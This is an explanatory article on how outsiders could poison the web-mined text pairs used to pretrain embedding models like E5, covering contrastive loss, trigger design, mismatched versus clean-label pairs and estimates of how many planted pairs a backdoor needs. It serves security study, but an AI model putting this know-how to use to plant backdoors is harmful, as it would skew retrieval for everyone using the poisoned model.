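# Poisoning the web-mined text pairs used to pretrain embedding models

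## How do embedding models learn from text pairs collected on the web?

A text embedding model is a neural network that turns a piece of text into a fixed-length list of numbers, called a vector, so that related texts get nearby vectors. Search engines and chatbots that look things up before answering use these models to decide which documents to retrieve. Developers often pretrain them on hundreds of millions of text pairs that software has gathered from forums, encyclopedias, scientific papers and ordinary web pages. Outsiders can write on some of those sites, so someone might be able to change how a finished model behaves just by publishing text that the software gathers. Whether this could work depends a good deal on how the model learns from the pairs.

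### Ranking documents by their vectors

*On The Role of Pretrained Language Models in General-Purpose Text Embeddings* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) defines an embedding as a vector of *d* real numbers, where *d* is the same for texts of any length. In the models it surveys, *d* is mostly between 384 and 4,096. The individual numbers have no readable meaning, but how closely two vectors point in the same direction matters. The usual measure of this is cosine similarity, which is the dot product of the two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones.

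*Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering* (Karpukhin, Oğuz and colleagues, 2020) gives an example of how embedding models can improve on keyword search. Someone asks who the bad guy in *The Lord of the Rings* is, and the best passage describes an actor who played "the villain Sauron". A keyword system such as BM25, a standard formula that scores documents by the words they share with the query, has trouble finding this passage because it doesn't contain "bad guy". An embedding model can give "bad guy" and "villain" similar vectors. Searching by comparing vectors is called dense retrieval.

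Before anyone searches, the operator runs every document through the embedder and stores the vectors in an index. Karpukhin and colleagues did this for 21 million passages of 100 words each from the English Wikipedia. When a query comes in, the system computes its vector, ranks the stored vectors by similarity and returns the top passages, usually 20 to 100 in their setting. In their system, a second model then read those passages and picked out the answer. Today, in retrieval-augmented generation, a large language model receives the top passages along with the user's question and writes its answer from them. Because the model receives only those passages, a ranking error can leave out a document it needed or lead it to rely on a bad one.

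### The E5 recipe

E5, a family of three embedding models from Microsoft, is a well-documented example of pretraining on web pairs. In *Text Embeddings by Weakly-Supervised Contrastive Pre-training*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2022) started from small general language models such as BERT, which had already learned some English but produced poor vectors for search. They then built a dataset called CCPairs from parts of the web where the layout puts two related texts side by side.

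| Source | What makes up a pair | Example | Pairs after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| S2ORC, a corpus of scientific papers | Title and abstract; title and cited title; abstract and cited abstract | A title about reservoir optimization, with an abstract on dynamic programming | 90 million |
| Common Crawl, an archive of web pages | Page title and passage | The name of a county intake unit, with a passage on what its caseworkers do | 69 million |
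| Reddit | Post and upvoted comment | A question about what makes a good client, with a reply praising those who pay on time | 60 million |
| Wikipedia | Article name plus section heading, and passage | "Lexden History", with a passage on Iron Age fortifications | 24 million |
| Stack Exchange | Question and upvoted answer | A question about whether killing Python affects the Apache web server, with a reply | 19 million |
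| News sites | Headline or highlight, and passage | A headline on LG Display's quarterly loss, with the Reuters report | 3 million |
| Others, including WikiHow and Yahoo Answers | Mixed | | 6 million |

After simple rules removed the worst pairs, the initial collection contained about 1.3 billion, most of them from Reddit and Common Crawl. A consistency filter then cut this to about 270 million by keeping a pair only if a model ranked its second text among the top matches for its first.

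Pretraining ran for 20,000 steps. At each step the network processed a batch of 32,768 pairs and adjusted its parameters once. The whole run therefore processed about 655 million pairs, counting repeats, or roughly two and a half passes through the dataset. Wang and colleagues gave the scientific papers a sampling weight of 0.3 to keep them from dominating. If that weight works as it appears to, a Reddit or Wikipedia pair was used about three times and a pair from a scientific paper about once. The network also read at most the first 128 tokens (words or pieces of words) of each text, so anything further down a long web page had no effect at this stage. Pretraining didn't take extraordinary resources, since the largest of the three models needed 64 graphics processors for two days.

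A second stage, fine-tuning, used three much smaller datasets with human labels. Two, MS MARCO and Natural Questions, match questions to passages that answer them. The third labels sentence pairs by whether one sentence follows from the other or contradicts it.

Wang and colleagues' measurements suggest that the web pairs contribute a large part of what the released model can do, so the origin of those pairs matters. On a standard set of 15 retrieval tests, scored from 0 to 100 by how high the relevant documents rank, the mid-sized model reached 42.9 after pretraining on web pairs alone, slightly above BM25's 41.7. The same starting network reached 41.5 with only fine-tuning on carefully labeled data, and 48.7 with both stages.

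### The loss function

Contrastive pretraining pulls the two texts of a pair together and pushes them away from other texts. The formula that does this, InfoNCE, comes from van den Oord, Li and Vinyals (2018), in *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding*, who treated the task as a multiple-choice question: given one item, find its true partner among *N* candidates. For one batch of text pairs, E5's version is

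$$L = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\frac{e^{\cos(q_i,\,p_i)/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{n}e^{\cos(q_i,\,p_j)/\tau}}$$

Here *L* is the loss, the number that training minimizes, and *n* is the number of pairs in the batch, which is 32,768 for E5. For pair *i*, $q_i$ is the vector of the first text (the "query") and $p_i$ is the vector of the second (the "passage"). The index *j* runs over all the passages in the batch, including $p_i$. The function cos is cosine similarity, log is the natural logarithm and *e* is its base. The constant τ (tau), called the temperature, controls how strongly small differences in similarity affect the loss. It is 0.01 in E5.

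The fraction is the probability the model assigns to the right passage. If that probability is 1 for every query, the loss is zero. A model that assigned equal probability to all 32,768 passages would have a loss of about 10.4.

For each query, the other 32,767 passages in the batch serve as wrong answers, called in-batch negatives. They come from whatever other pairs the shuffle put in the same batch, and they add almost no computation because the network has to produce their vectors anyway.

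A batch of three pairs from the table above shows what happens. The similarities are invented, as they might stand partway through training.

| | Reply about Python and Apache | Reply about clients | Passage on Lexden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question about Python and Apache | 0.80, pull | 0.78, push | 0.75, push |
| Question about clients | 0.74, push | 0.79, pull | 0.73, push |
| Heading "Lexden History" | 0.71, push | 0.72, push | 0.82, pull |

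Training adjusts the network to raise the three figures on the diagonal and lower the other six. Nearly all the adjustment from this batch comes from the first row, because the Python question's own answer scores only slightly higher than an irrelevant reply about clients. Dividing that row by 0.01 gives scores of 80, 78 and 75, which the exponentials turn into probabilities of 87.6%, 11.8% and 0.6%, so the loss is 0.13. In the second row, the correct answer is already well ahead and the loss is 0.009. The third row's loss is below 0.0001.

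Wang and Liu (2020) show in *Understanding the Behaviour of Contrastive Loss* that the pull on the right passage is exactly as strong as all the pushes on the wrong ones combined, and that each wrong passage gets a share of the push in proportion to its probability. In the first row, the reply about clients takes 95% of the push and the Lexden passage 5%. At a temperature of 0.1, the split would be 57% to 43%. Their experiments used images, but this result follows from calculus alone, so it also holds for text. Their warning that extremely small temperatures ruin a model transfers less well, since E5 works at 0.01, far below the 0.07 they use as an example of a small temperature.

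Hard negatives are unrelated texts that developers choose because they look similar to the query. For each question, Karpukhin and colleagues added a passage that BM25 ranked highly but that did not contain the answer. Wang and colleagues tried this when pretraining E5 and gained about half a point in a run on 15 million pairs, but gave it up because running BM25 over more than 250 million pairs took too long. E5's pretraining therefore uses no hard negatives and relies on large batches instead. Increasing the batch from about 1,000 pairs to about 32,000 raised the average score on six retrieval tests from 45.8 to 51.6. E5's fine-tuning, where the data are small enough to search, uses seven hard negatives per example.

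Either kind of negative can actually be a good answer. If two pairs in a batch contain nearly the same question, training pushes each question away from the other's answer, even though that answer fits both. *RocketQA* (2020) describes a related problem in labelled data, where annotators are likely to miss some relevant passages, so a passage used as a hard negative may be a correct answer.

The formula has variants. The 2018 original had no temperature and compared vectors using a learned matrix instead of the cosine; *Temperature-Free Loss Function for Contrastive Learning* (2025) points out that most researchers now use the name InfoNCE for the later version. OpenAI's *Text and Code Embeddings by Contrastive Pre-Training* (2022) applies the formula in both directions, so the model must also match each passage to its query. *Choosing a Text Embedding Model* (2026) still calls contrastive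 training the dominant recipe for sentence and retrieval embedders, and NVIDIA's *Nemotron ColEmbed V2* (2026), which describes a family of models for searching page images, gives essentially the same loss. The training data has changed more, with developers of newer models often adding text written by language models.

### Placement as the label

In ordinary supervised learning, a person labels each example with the right answer. The 270 million pairs in CCPairs have no human labels. Two texts count as belonging together because one appeared below the other on a web page, or because one paper cited another. Researchers call such data weakly supervised. According to Zhang and colleagues, it is noisy but can run to billions of pairs at low cost, while carefully labelled sets are expensive and contain thousands to millions of pairs.

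Some human judgement does enter the data through votes. Wang and colleagues took upvoted answers from Stack Exchange and dropped Reddit comments with a score below 1. But a vote shows only that a reader liked a comment, not that anyone compared it with the post and judged that a search engine should return one for the other.

Van den Oord and colleagues show that the ideal scoring function under InfoNCE is proportional to the probability of the passage given the query, divided by the probability of the passage overall. A model that fitted its training data perfectly would therefore score a pair by how much more often its two texts occur together than chance would predict. This score reflects meaning only because people mostly put related texts next to each other. When unrelated texts are paired, training still pulls their vectors together.

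### Poisoning, backdoors and triggers

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks published by the US standards agency NIST, defines a poisoning attack as one that interferes with a model during training. In data poisoning, the attacker does this by controlling part of the training data. For an embedding model, a poisoned pair is a text pair that an attacker has written or altered to change the trained model.

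Some poisoning makes a model worse at everything, which its developers would probably notice in routine tests. A backdoor, which is behaviour that an attacker trains into a model, is harder to spot because it appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as a certain word, phrase or pattern. The first backdoor poisoning attack, BadNets (2017), targeted image classifiers. It added a small patch to some of the training images and changed their labels to the attacker's chosen class. The classifier learned to connect the patch with that class and afterwards put any image with the patch into it.

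An embedding model has no classes, so a backdoor in one would have to affect where it places texts in the vector space. A text containing the trigger might get a vector close to a group of texts chosen by the attacker, and then rank high for unrelated queries. The BadNets attack required changing labels, which is hard for an outsider when a company labels its own data. Web-mined texts are instead treated as a match because of where they appear, so someone who writes both a post and the reply beneath it supplies the two texts and their label. It is uncertain how much this helps an attacker in practice. *Rotation, Scale, and Translation Resilient Black-box Fingerprinting for Intellectual Property Protection* (2025) notes that backdoor research on embedding models is still at an early stage compared with work on images and text.

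A similar-looking attack targets the search corpus, the set of documents that a deployed retrieval system searches, instead of the embedder's training data. The attacker writes a document that an unmodified embedder will rank highly for certain questions and gets it into the corpus, where a language model may then read it. Vassilev and colleagues distinguish the two attacks by what the attacker controls: poisoning requires "training data control", while altering documents that a system reads as it runs requires "resource control". Other researchers use "poisoning" more loosely. PoisonedRAG, for example, is a well-known attack on search corpora that leaves the embedder unchanged.

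An attacker could use the same forum post to target a search corpus or a training set, but the effects of poisoning training data can reach further and last longer. A document planted in a search corpus affects the systems that have indexed it, and the operator can end the attack by deleting it. A poisoned training pair changes the model's parameters. If the attack works, everyone who downloads the model also gets the backdoor, including companies whose own documents are clean, and deleting the original post after training doesn't remove it.

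## How can a planted pair put a backdoor in an embedding model?

The attacker can only publish text, such as a forum post and a reply to it, on sites where anyone can post. The developer's software gathers the text, decides which pieces form a pair, cleans and shuffles the collection, and trains the model. The attacker can't change the training code, the model's weights or the dataset files, and can't control which negatives a planted pair is compared with or how often training uses it.

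### Attackers who supply the model

Much of the published work on backdoors in text retrievers assumes a far more powerful attacker, who trains the model and then hands it over. *Apple of Sodom* (Chen, Xin and colleagues, 2022) describes one such attack, BadCSE. The attacker downloads a clean language model, fine-tunes it into a better sentence embedder while adding a backdoor, and shares the result on a site such as Hugging Face. The researchers inserted rare trigger strings like "cf" and "mn" at random positions in a number of sentences equal to 10% of the training set.

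In one version of BadCSE, the attacker's training code reverses the vector of the clean sentence before computing the loss. After training, adding the trigger to a sentence makes its vector point the opposite way. On triggered sentences from a standard similarity test, a clean model's scores had a correlation of 0.86 with human ratings, compared with −0.82 for the backdoored model. This attack requires control of the training code, so someone who can only plant text on the web couldn't carry it out.

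The other version is closer to what an outsider might manage. It pairs every triggered sentence with the same fixed sentence, a line of praise for a documentary, so training pulls all triggered sentences towards one place in the vector space. Chen and colleagues report success rates of 92% to 98%, based on how similar the triggered sentences became to the fixed one. The attack doesn't require changes to the training code, but it needs many poisoned pairs and was fairly weak at poisoning rates below 10%. When they used labelled data, they also chose the negatives, which an outsider can't do. The backdoor carried over to most of six classification tasks, but for those they trained only a small classifier on top of the unchanged embedder, so it's unclear whether the backdoor would survive a second round of training like E5's.

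Later attacks also start from a supplied model. *Backdoor in the Loop* (Xu, Hua and Xiao, 2026) fine-tuned an E5 retriever on 27,500 clean examples and 2,752 poisoned ones. When a question contained the word "author", the system's F1, a 0–100 score for word overlap with the correct answer, fell from 54 to 26 on a set of multi-step questions. *Exploring the Security Threats of Retriever Backdoors in Retrieval-Augmented Code Generation* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2025) combined a supplied retriever with planted documents. The planted snippets of vulnerable code equalled 0.05% of the collection and reached the top five results in 51% of targeted cases.

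*Retrieved But Not Reliable* (2026), a survey of attacks on retrieval-augmented generation, distinguishes attackers who change the retriever during training from those who only add documents later. In its example of a retriever backdoor, the attacker again trains the model. Apparently no one has published an experiment that plants text in the pairs used to pretrain a general text embedder and then tests the finished model. The analysis below therefore relies on the loss function and on experiments that poisoned the training data of smaller, task-specific retrievers.

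### What the attacker might want

An attacker could have at least three aims, which differ in what the planted pairs have in common and in whether the attacker also has to get a document into the search corpus.

| Aim | What the planted pairs share | What the search corpus must contain |
|---|---|---|
| One particular query returns one particular text | The query and the text, perhaps reworded | That text or a close copy, which the attacker must plant unless it is already there |
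| Any query with the trigger returns a chosen kind of text | The trigger in the first text, and the chosen kind of text as the second | Any text of that kind, which may well be there already |
| Texts that share a trigger match each other | The trigger in both texts, on any topic | A document with the trigger in it, which the attacker will usually have to plant |

Tying one query to one text is strictly targeted poisoning rather than a backdoor, because no separate trigger switches it on. Carlini and Terzis (2021) make this distinction in *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, a study of models that match images with captions, and reserve "backdoor" for attacks that work on any input carrying the trigger. A single query, such as a question about which of two products is safer, could still be worth attacking if many people type it.

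An outsider would benefit most from a backdoor that sends triggered queries to a chosen kind of text. Someone who poisons a general embedder can't know which companies will use it or what documents they will search, so an attack that works with documents already in place could reach many more companies. Xu and colleagues designed their targeted attack for this situation. It promotes one document already in the victim's collection, without the attacker needing permission to add, edit or delete anything. Their example is a company that indexes scientific papers or official documentation, which an attacker can read but not change. However, their attacker knows the collection while training the retriever, and an outsider might not.

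To carry out an attack that makes texts containing a trigger match each other, the attacker usually needs access to both the training data and the search corpus. But the attacker can choose which document to promote after training, because the document can be about anything as long as it contains the trigger.

The aims can overlap, because pulling many triggered inputs to the same region also puts them close together. Carlini and Terzis trained a model to place any image with a small checkerboard patch near captions of a chosen class. Pairs of images with the patch then had an average similarity of 0.78, compared with about 0.1 for pairs of ordinary images.

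### The pull of one pair

The loss function shows how strongly a single planted pair acts on the model. For one query, let $s_+$ be its cosine similarity to its own passage, let $s_j$ be its similarity to passage *j* in the batch, and let *p* be the probability that the model gives to its own passage. The query's share of the loss, before averaging over the batch, is

$$L = -\log p = -\frac{s_+}{\tau} + \log\sum_{j} e^{s_j/\tau}$$

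where the sum includes the query's own passage. Differentiating with respect to $s_+$ gives −1/τ from the first term and *p*/τ from the second, so

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial s_+} = -\frac{1-p}{\tau}$$

Wang and Liu derive the same expression. Because of the minus sign, raising the similarity lowers the loss, so training raises the similarity. How strongly it does so depends on 1 − *p*, the probability that the model still gives to wrong passages. E5 uses a temperature τ of 0.01, so dividing by τ multiplies 1 − *p* by 100.

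Suppose that there is only one negative, with a similarity of 0.75 to the query.

| Similarity to its own passage | Probability *p* | Gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.007 | −99.3 |
| 0.75 | 0.5 | −50 |
| 0.80 | 0.993 | −0.7 |

The pair at 0.70 pulls about 148 times as hard as the pair at 0.80, although their similarities differ by only 0.10. This is because a low temperature makes the pull drop from nearly full strength to nearly nothing over a narrow range of similarity. At a temperature of 0.1, the same two pairs would pull at 62% and 38% of full strength. The multiplication by 100 applies to every pair, so it doesn't itself favour poisoned pairs.

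The strength of the pull therefore depends on whether the two texts of a planted pair belong together. In a mismatched pair, such as a question about Python followed by a passage on Iron Age fortifications, the texts start out no more similar than two random texts. Many negatives score higher than the planted passage, so *p* is close to zero and the pair pulls at almost full strength until the model learns some way to bring the texts together. Clean-label poisoning uses two texts that do belong together and adds only the trigger. If the model already ranks the right passage first because the topics match, the pair has little pull left to teach it the trigger.

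Using a single negative exaggerates the contrast, because each query in an E5 batch has 32,767. If all of them had a similarity of 0.70 to the query, a true pair at 0.80 would have a *p* of only 0.40 and would still pull at 60% of full strength. Its pull would practically disappear at a similarity of about 0.85. Clean-label pairs in a large batch can therefore have some effect, especially early in training, but a mismatched pair pulls harder and for longer.

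### From one pair to a trigger

According to *Model-Aware Contrastive Learning* (2022), each gradient step pushes the query's vector towards its own passage and away from a weighted average of the negatives, in which the most similar negatives count most. Training moves these vectors by changing parameters that the network uses for all texts, so a planted pair can affect queries that its author never wrote.

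A network can fit a single mismatched pair by learning to recognise that exact question, by moving the passage's embedding, or by responding to the trigger, and nothing about the pair makes the last more likely. If many pairs have different questions that share only the trigger, linking the trigger to the target improves the fit for all of them, while memorising a question improves it for only one.

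Carlini and Terzis studied models that embed images and captions with separate networks. Training on a planted pair can move either embedding, so to attack the image network, they paired the same image with many different captions. Moving one image's embedding is easier than moving every caption's. For their backdoor, they also varied the images so that they had only the trigger patch in common. Text embedders often use one network for both sides, but the same reasoning about shared features should apply.

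### Mismatched and true pairs in code search

In *BadCS*, Qi, Yang and colleagues (2023) tested a backdoor directly, on a small scale, in code search. A code-search model is an embedder that matches English descriptions with code, and developers train it on pairs of the two with a contrastive loss. The researchers added a keyword to some descriptions and a few lines of harmless dead code to the snippets paired with them. To measure success, they took the snippet ranked 500th for a query, inserted the dead code and checked whether the snippet reached the top five when the query contained the keyword.

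They set the share of poisoned pairs at 10% and tried both types of pair on two small models.

| Model and programming language | True pairs with triggers added | Mismatched pairs with triggers added |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network, Python | 0.04% | 92.9% |
| Recurrent network, Java | 0.16% | 94.9% |
| Small transformer, Python | 0.02% | 99.96% |
| Small transformer, Java | 0.10% | 97.9% |

Qi and colleagues attribute the failure of the true pairs to words that the description and the code already share, such as "string" and "number". The model learns from those words and ignores the link between the keyword and the dead code, much as one would expect from the gradient. When the two texts have little in common, the model has little besides the triggers to learn from.

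The size of this gap may not hold for other models, because the comparison covers only the two small ones. On two larger, pretrained code models, true pairs did somewhat better, with success rates between 0.6% and 9.2%. The full BadCS method reached 81% to 98% on those models, but it also changes the training procedure, so those results don't show what mismatched pairs could do on their own.

*Backdooring Neural Code Search* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes an attacker closer to an outsider, who can poison some of the training data but has no control over training and doesn't need to know the model's design. The attack used true pairs and linked an ordinary word in the description, such as "file", to a short token added to a function or variable name. Depending on the word, this affected about 5% to 12% of the training set.

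The attack moved snippets from around the middle of the rankings to the top 11% on average, but only 1.6% of them reached the top five. In a corpus of a million documents, a snippet in the top 11% could still rank as low as 110,000th, where no user or chatbot would look. The attack worked much better on snippets that already ranked high. When Sun and colleagues added the token to the snippet in 11th place, it entered the top five in 40% of cases. A clean-label backdoor of this strength could change which of several plausible results ranks first, but it would rarely bring an irrelevant document to the top.

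Li and colleagues found a similar pattern while designing their supplied retriever. They attribute the earlier attack's weakness to the fact that it preserved the code's meaning, so the retriever could keep relying on meaning. When they disrupted the meaning slightly, top-five success rose from about 1% to about 40%. An attacker who mismatches pairs gets a stronger effect from each pair, but consistency filters are designed to remove mismatched pairs.

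### Grammar errors as a trigger

*Whispers in Grammars* (Long, Deng and colleagues, 2024) reports the most detailed test of clean-label poisoning in a text retriever. The trigger is a grammatical mistake. The backdoor is meant to make queries with mistakes match passages with mistakes, regardless of topic, while correct queries work as usual. Real users would trigger it by making such mistakes accidentally.

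To make the errors realistic, Long and colleagues used a collection of student essays in which annotators had marked 27 types of mistake, such as wrong articles, prepositions and verb forms. From it they built a list of 1,037 replacements and applied each about as often as the students had made that mistake. They added errors to both the question and the correct passage in 20% of the training pairs, but kept each question with its correct passage. One poisoned question reads "Who starring in the movie Logan's Run?", and its passage calls the film "an 1976 American science fiction action films".

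They then trained a retriever on the poisoned data with the same set-up as Karpukhin and colleagues, including the search corpus of 21 million Wikipedia passages. They added 10,000 passages with grammar errors (0.048% of the total) to that corpus to represent the attacker's documents, and tested the retriever on five sets of questions. In the table, a triggered query is a question with grammar errors added.

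| Question set | Correct passage in top five, clean queries: clean model / backdoored model | Attacker's passage in top five, clean queries | Attacker's passage in top five, triggered queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 33.5% / 34.1% | 1.5% | 52.2% |
| TriviaQA | 70.5% / 71.1% | 0.8% | 41.9% |
| Natural Questions | 68.5% / 67.4% | 0.5% | 18.9% |
| WebQuestions | 59.5% / 59.7% | 0.3% | 12.5% |
| CuratedTREC | 69.9% / 68.9% | 0.4% | 8.8% |

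On clean queries, the backdoored model scored within about one point of the clean model, so a developer who ran only the usual tests would see nothing wrong. On SQuAD, more than half of the triggered queries retrieved an attacker's passage in the top five results, but on three of the five question sets, fewer than 20% did.

The topic of the planted passages made little difference. In a smaller test, Long and colleagues replaced the Wikipedia-style passages with 100 film reviews containing grammar errors. The share of triggered queries that returned a planted passage in the top 25 rose slightly, from 11.8% to 14.5%. This is evidence that the model had learned to match errors with errors, regardless of subject.

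An unmodified retriever might also rank ungrammatical passages a little higher for ungrammatical questions, but the table of main results gives the clean model's figures only for clean queries. Long and colleagues do make the comparison for Contriever, a retriever pretrained without labels. After 1,000 steps of fine-tuning, the poisoned version returned an attacker's passage in the top five for 8.9% of triggered queries, compared with 1.6% for the clean version. Most of the effect in Contriever therefore comes from the poisoning, although the effect is much smaller than the one reported for SQuAD.

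### How negatives change the result

Long and colleagues also varied the negatives, which an attacker couldn't control. The table shows how often WebQuestions queries returned an attacker's passage in the top 50. The hard negatives come from BM25, as in Karpukhin and colleagues' system.

| Negatives for each training query | Triggered queries | Clean queries |
|---|---|---|
| 127 in-batch | 14.7% | 1.7% |
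| 127 in-batch, leaving out poisoned passages | 25.7% | 7.0% |
| 63 in-batch and 64 hard | 32.9% | 3.9% |
| 63 in-batch and 64 hard, leaving out poisoned passages | 72.7% | 22.0% |
| 128 hard | 82.7% | 40.9% |

Their explanation is that poisoned pairs in the same batch push each other apart. With 20% of the data poisoned, about 25 of a query's 127 in-batch negatives also contain grammar errors. The loss pulls a triggered query towards its own ungrammatical passage but pushes it away from those 25, so bad grammar does little to identify the right passage. Hard negatives come almost entirely from clean text. If they are the only negatives, bad grammar distinguishes the right passage from almost all the wrong ones, and the model can use it as a shortcut.

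The runs that left out poisoned passages test this explanation. With mixed negatives, success rises from 32.9% to 72.7%, which fits the explanation well. With in-batch negatives alone, it rises only from 14.7% to 25.7%, still far short of 82.7%, so something else must contribute. One possible factor, based on the loss, is that hard negatives are on the same topic as the query. Topic alone then doesn't identify the right passage, so *p* stays low and even a true pair still produces a large update. Long and colleagues didn't test this.

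The 82.7% is also less impressive given the last column, which shows that a model trained only on hard negatives returned an attacker's passage for 41% of grammatical queries. The backdoor was therefore no longer hidden. Mixed negatives gave a weaker attack that would be much harder to notice.

E5's pretraining uses only in-batch negatives, the setting in which this attack did worst. That may protect E5 less than it seems to, because poisoned pairs push against each other only when they are in the same batch. If one pair in a million were poisoned and batches held 32,768 pairs, a poisoned pair would share its batch with another only about 3% of the time. An attacker with few pairs would almost never have this problem, but would also have far fewer pairs to teach the model the trigger.

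These results are hard to apply to web-scale pretraining, mainly because an outsider could plant only a small share of the pairs. Long and colleagues poisoned a fifth of the training data for a retriever that answers one type of question, and the largest of their five training sets has about 70,000 questions. A fifth of E5's 270 million pairs would be 54 million, nearly as many as E5 took from Reddit. Even 5%, the lowest share they tried, would be 13.5 million. They also edited pairs already in the dataset, whereas an outsider can mostly only add new ones. Their experiment shows that a contrastive text retriever can learn a trigger from true pairs alone, but not that it would do so from the share of the data an outsider could realistically supply.

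## How many planted pairs would it take?

Long and colleagues poisoned a fifth of their training data, which no outsider could do to E5. Attacks on models that match images with captions have needed a far smaller share, in one case three pairs out of 3 million. Those models learn from web-mined pairs with nearly the same loss as E5, so attacks on them are the best available guide to how many pairs an attacker would need to plant. For E5's 270 million pairs, those attacks suggest a wide range, from a few hundred planted pairs to about 27,000, depending largely on whether the number of planted pairs matters or their share of the data.

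### Three pairs in 3 million

The models in these experiments follow a design called CLIP. To classify a picture, a CLIP model compares the picture's vector with the vectors of short descriptions of each class and picks the closest.

Carlini and Terzis trained CLIP models on two web collections, of 3 million and 15 million captioned images. For their targeted attack, they chose a picture and one of 1,000 classes at random, then added between 1 and 512 pairs that joined the picture to captions about that class. Three such pairs among 3 million put the picture in the chosen class 40% of the time. Fifteen among 15 million did so 20% of the time. The planted share was 0.0001% in both cases, but the attack succeeded half as often on the larger collection. The targeted tests used 32 models, so chance may explain part of the difference, and the two collections differ in more than size.

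A backdoor took about a hundred times as many pairs. Carlini and Terzis put a small patch on 300 different pictures, or 0.01% of the 3 million, and gave them captions about the chosen class. They trained 32 models at each poisoning rate, and at this rate the attack succeeded 50% of the time on new pictures with the patch. None of the poisoned models did significantly worse on ordinary pictures.

These counts are of different pairs. Copies of one pair would probably not work as well, because training could fit them by moving the caption's vector instead of the picture's. For the same reason, someone attacking a text embedder would want many different passages of the chosen kind and many different questions containing the trigger.

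The number also depends on the trigger. With 75 poisoned pictures, the patch had an effect only if it was always in the same corner. Above about 300, patches in random positions gave a much stronger attack than patches in a fixed corner. A fixed word is probably more like the patch in a fixed corner, and a loose pattern such as bad grammar is probably more like the randomly placed patch, so a fixed word may need fewer examples.

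### Larger datasets and poisoned captions

Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, used a dataset of about 400 million images, larger than E5's. Their attacker could replace images but couldn't change the captions. To save computing time, they trained one model with 20 attacks in it, each targeting one picture and using 1,000 replaced images (0.00025% of the data). Ten attacks were meant to make the model misclassify a picture, and six worked. The other ten were meant to make a safety filter for the image generator Stable Diffusion flag a harmless picture as unsafe, and about nine worked. The researchers didn't try fewer than 1,000 images per attack, so that may be more than necessary. But each attack affected only one picture, and a backdoor at this scale might need many more replaced images.

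Both studies poisoned the image side. Yao, Zhao and colleagues (*ToxicTextCLIP*, 2025) poisoned the captions, which is closer to what an attacker would do to a text embedder. They trained CLIP models on 1 million pairs. For one backdoor, they took 20 pictures of boats, gave each five captions about other things, and added the rare string "zx" to every caption. That made 100 planted pairs, or 0.01% of the data.

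After training, they added "zx" to ordinary captions and used them as search queries. The top result was a picture of a boat 93% of the time, compared with 0.4% for a clean model. When they picked the planted captions at random, instead of having their software select and rewrite them, the rate was still 72%. On a second, noisier collection, the rate was 71% with the software's captions and 50% with random ones.

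This attack is the image version of a backdoor that sends triggered queries to a chosen kind of text. It used mismatched pairs, which shift the embeddings most. The test was also easy, because the pool held only 25 pictures per class and few other pictures could outrank a boat. In a search corpus of millions of passages, the attack would have to place a triggered query's embedding much more precisely.

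| Experiment | Training pairs | Planted pairs | Share | Passes through the data | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Terzis, one picture | 3 million | 3 | 0.0001% | 30 | 40% |
| Carlini and Terzis, one picture | 15 million | 15 | 0.0001% | 30 | 20% |
| Carlini and Terzis, patch as trigger | 3 million | 300 | 0.01% | 30 | 50% |
| Carlini and colleagues, wrong class for one picture | 400 million | 1,000 | 0.00025% | 32 | 60% |
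| Carlini and colleagues, one picture flagged as unsafe | 400 million | 1,000 | 0.00025% | 32 | about 90% |
| Yao and colleagues, one picture | 1 million | 35 | 0.0035% | 10 | 96% |
| Yao and colleagues, "zx" as trigger | 1 million | 100 | 0.01% | 10 | 93% |

E5 made only about two and a half passes through its data, far fewer than any of these models, but that might not protect it much. When Yao and colleagues tracked their attacks during training, the single-picture attack reached 50% by the second pass, and the backdoors exceeded 40% within two or three passes.

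### Share or count

Researchers studying language models long assumed that an attack's success depends on the attacker's share of the training data, which would make larger datasets safer because the attacker would have to write more. In *Persistent Pre-training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) gave the attacker 0.1% of the pretraining text, and found that a trigger for producing gibberish still worked at 0.001%. But every model in that study was trained on the same 100 billion tokens, so the results don't show whether the share or the number of poisoned examples matters.

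Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, separated the number of planted documents from their share of the training text. They trained 72 language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, giving the largest more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. In each model's training text they planted 100, 250 or 500 documents in which a trigger was followed by gibberish. With 250 documents, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger. With 100, the attack failed. The attack with 250 documents was no weaker on the largest model, where they made up 0.00016% of the training text, than on the smallest, where they made up 0.0035%.

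A study that kept the share fixed gives some support for this. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) planted text that favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. When 0.001% of the training tokens were planted, a model with 65 million parameters chose the favoured company 3 percentage points more often than a clean model did, and the difference was 11 points for a model with 1.3 billion parameters. The larger model was trained on 20 times as much text, which included about 520,000 planted tokens instead of 26,000. If only the share mattered, the two effects should have been similar, though larger models may also learn more from each example.

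The most relevant test for embedders is an older one that used a contrastive loss. Carlini and Terzis kept 300 planted pairs and increased the whole dataset from 50,000 pairs to 3 million, which cut the planted share from 0.6% to 0.01%. The backdoor's strength, measured by how similar the vectors of pictures with the patch became, barely changed. With 75 planted pairs, the backdoor kept its strength up to 1 million total pairs but weakened at 2 and 3 million. The count therefore mattered more than the share over most of this range. E5's dataset is 90 times as large as the largest one in this test, so 300 pairs might be too few there.

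In the same study, larger models were easier to backdoor. Attempts to plant a backdoor always failed in a model with 1 million parameters, sometimes succeeded in one with 5 million, and always succeeded in one with 30 million.

### Why 250 documents may not mean 250 pairs

If the trigger is rare, there is some reason to expect that the number of planted pairs matters for text embedders too. Clean pairs almost never contain a string like "zx", so adding millions of them gives training few chances to undo what the model learned from the planted pairs. If the trigger were an ordinary word like "file", the number of clean pairs containing it would grow with the dataset, and each would pull the word back towards its normal use, so the planted pairs' share of the dataset would probably matter more. No one has tested this difference in a text embedder.

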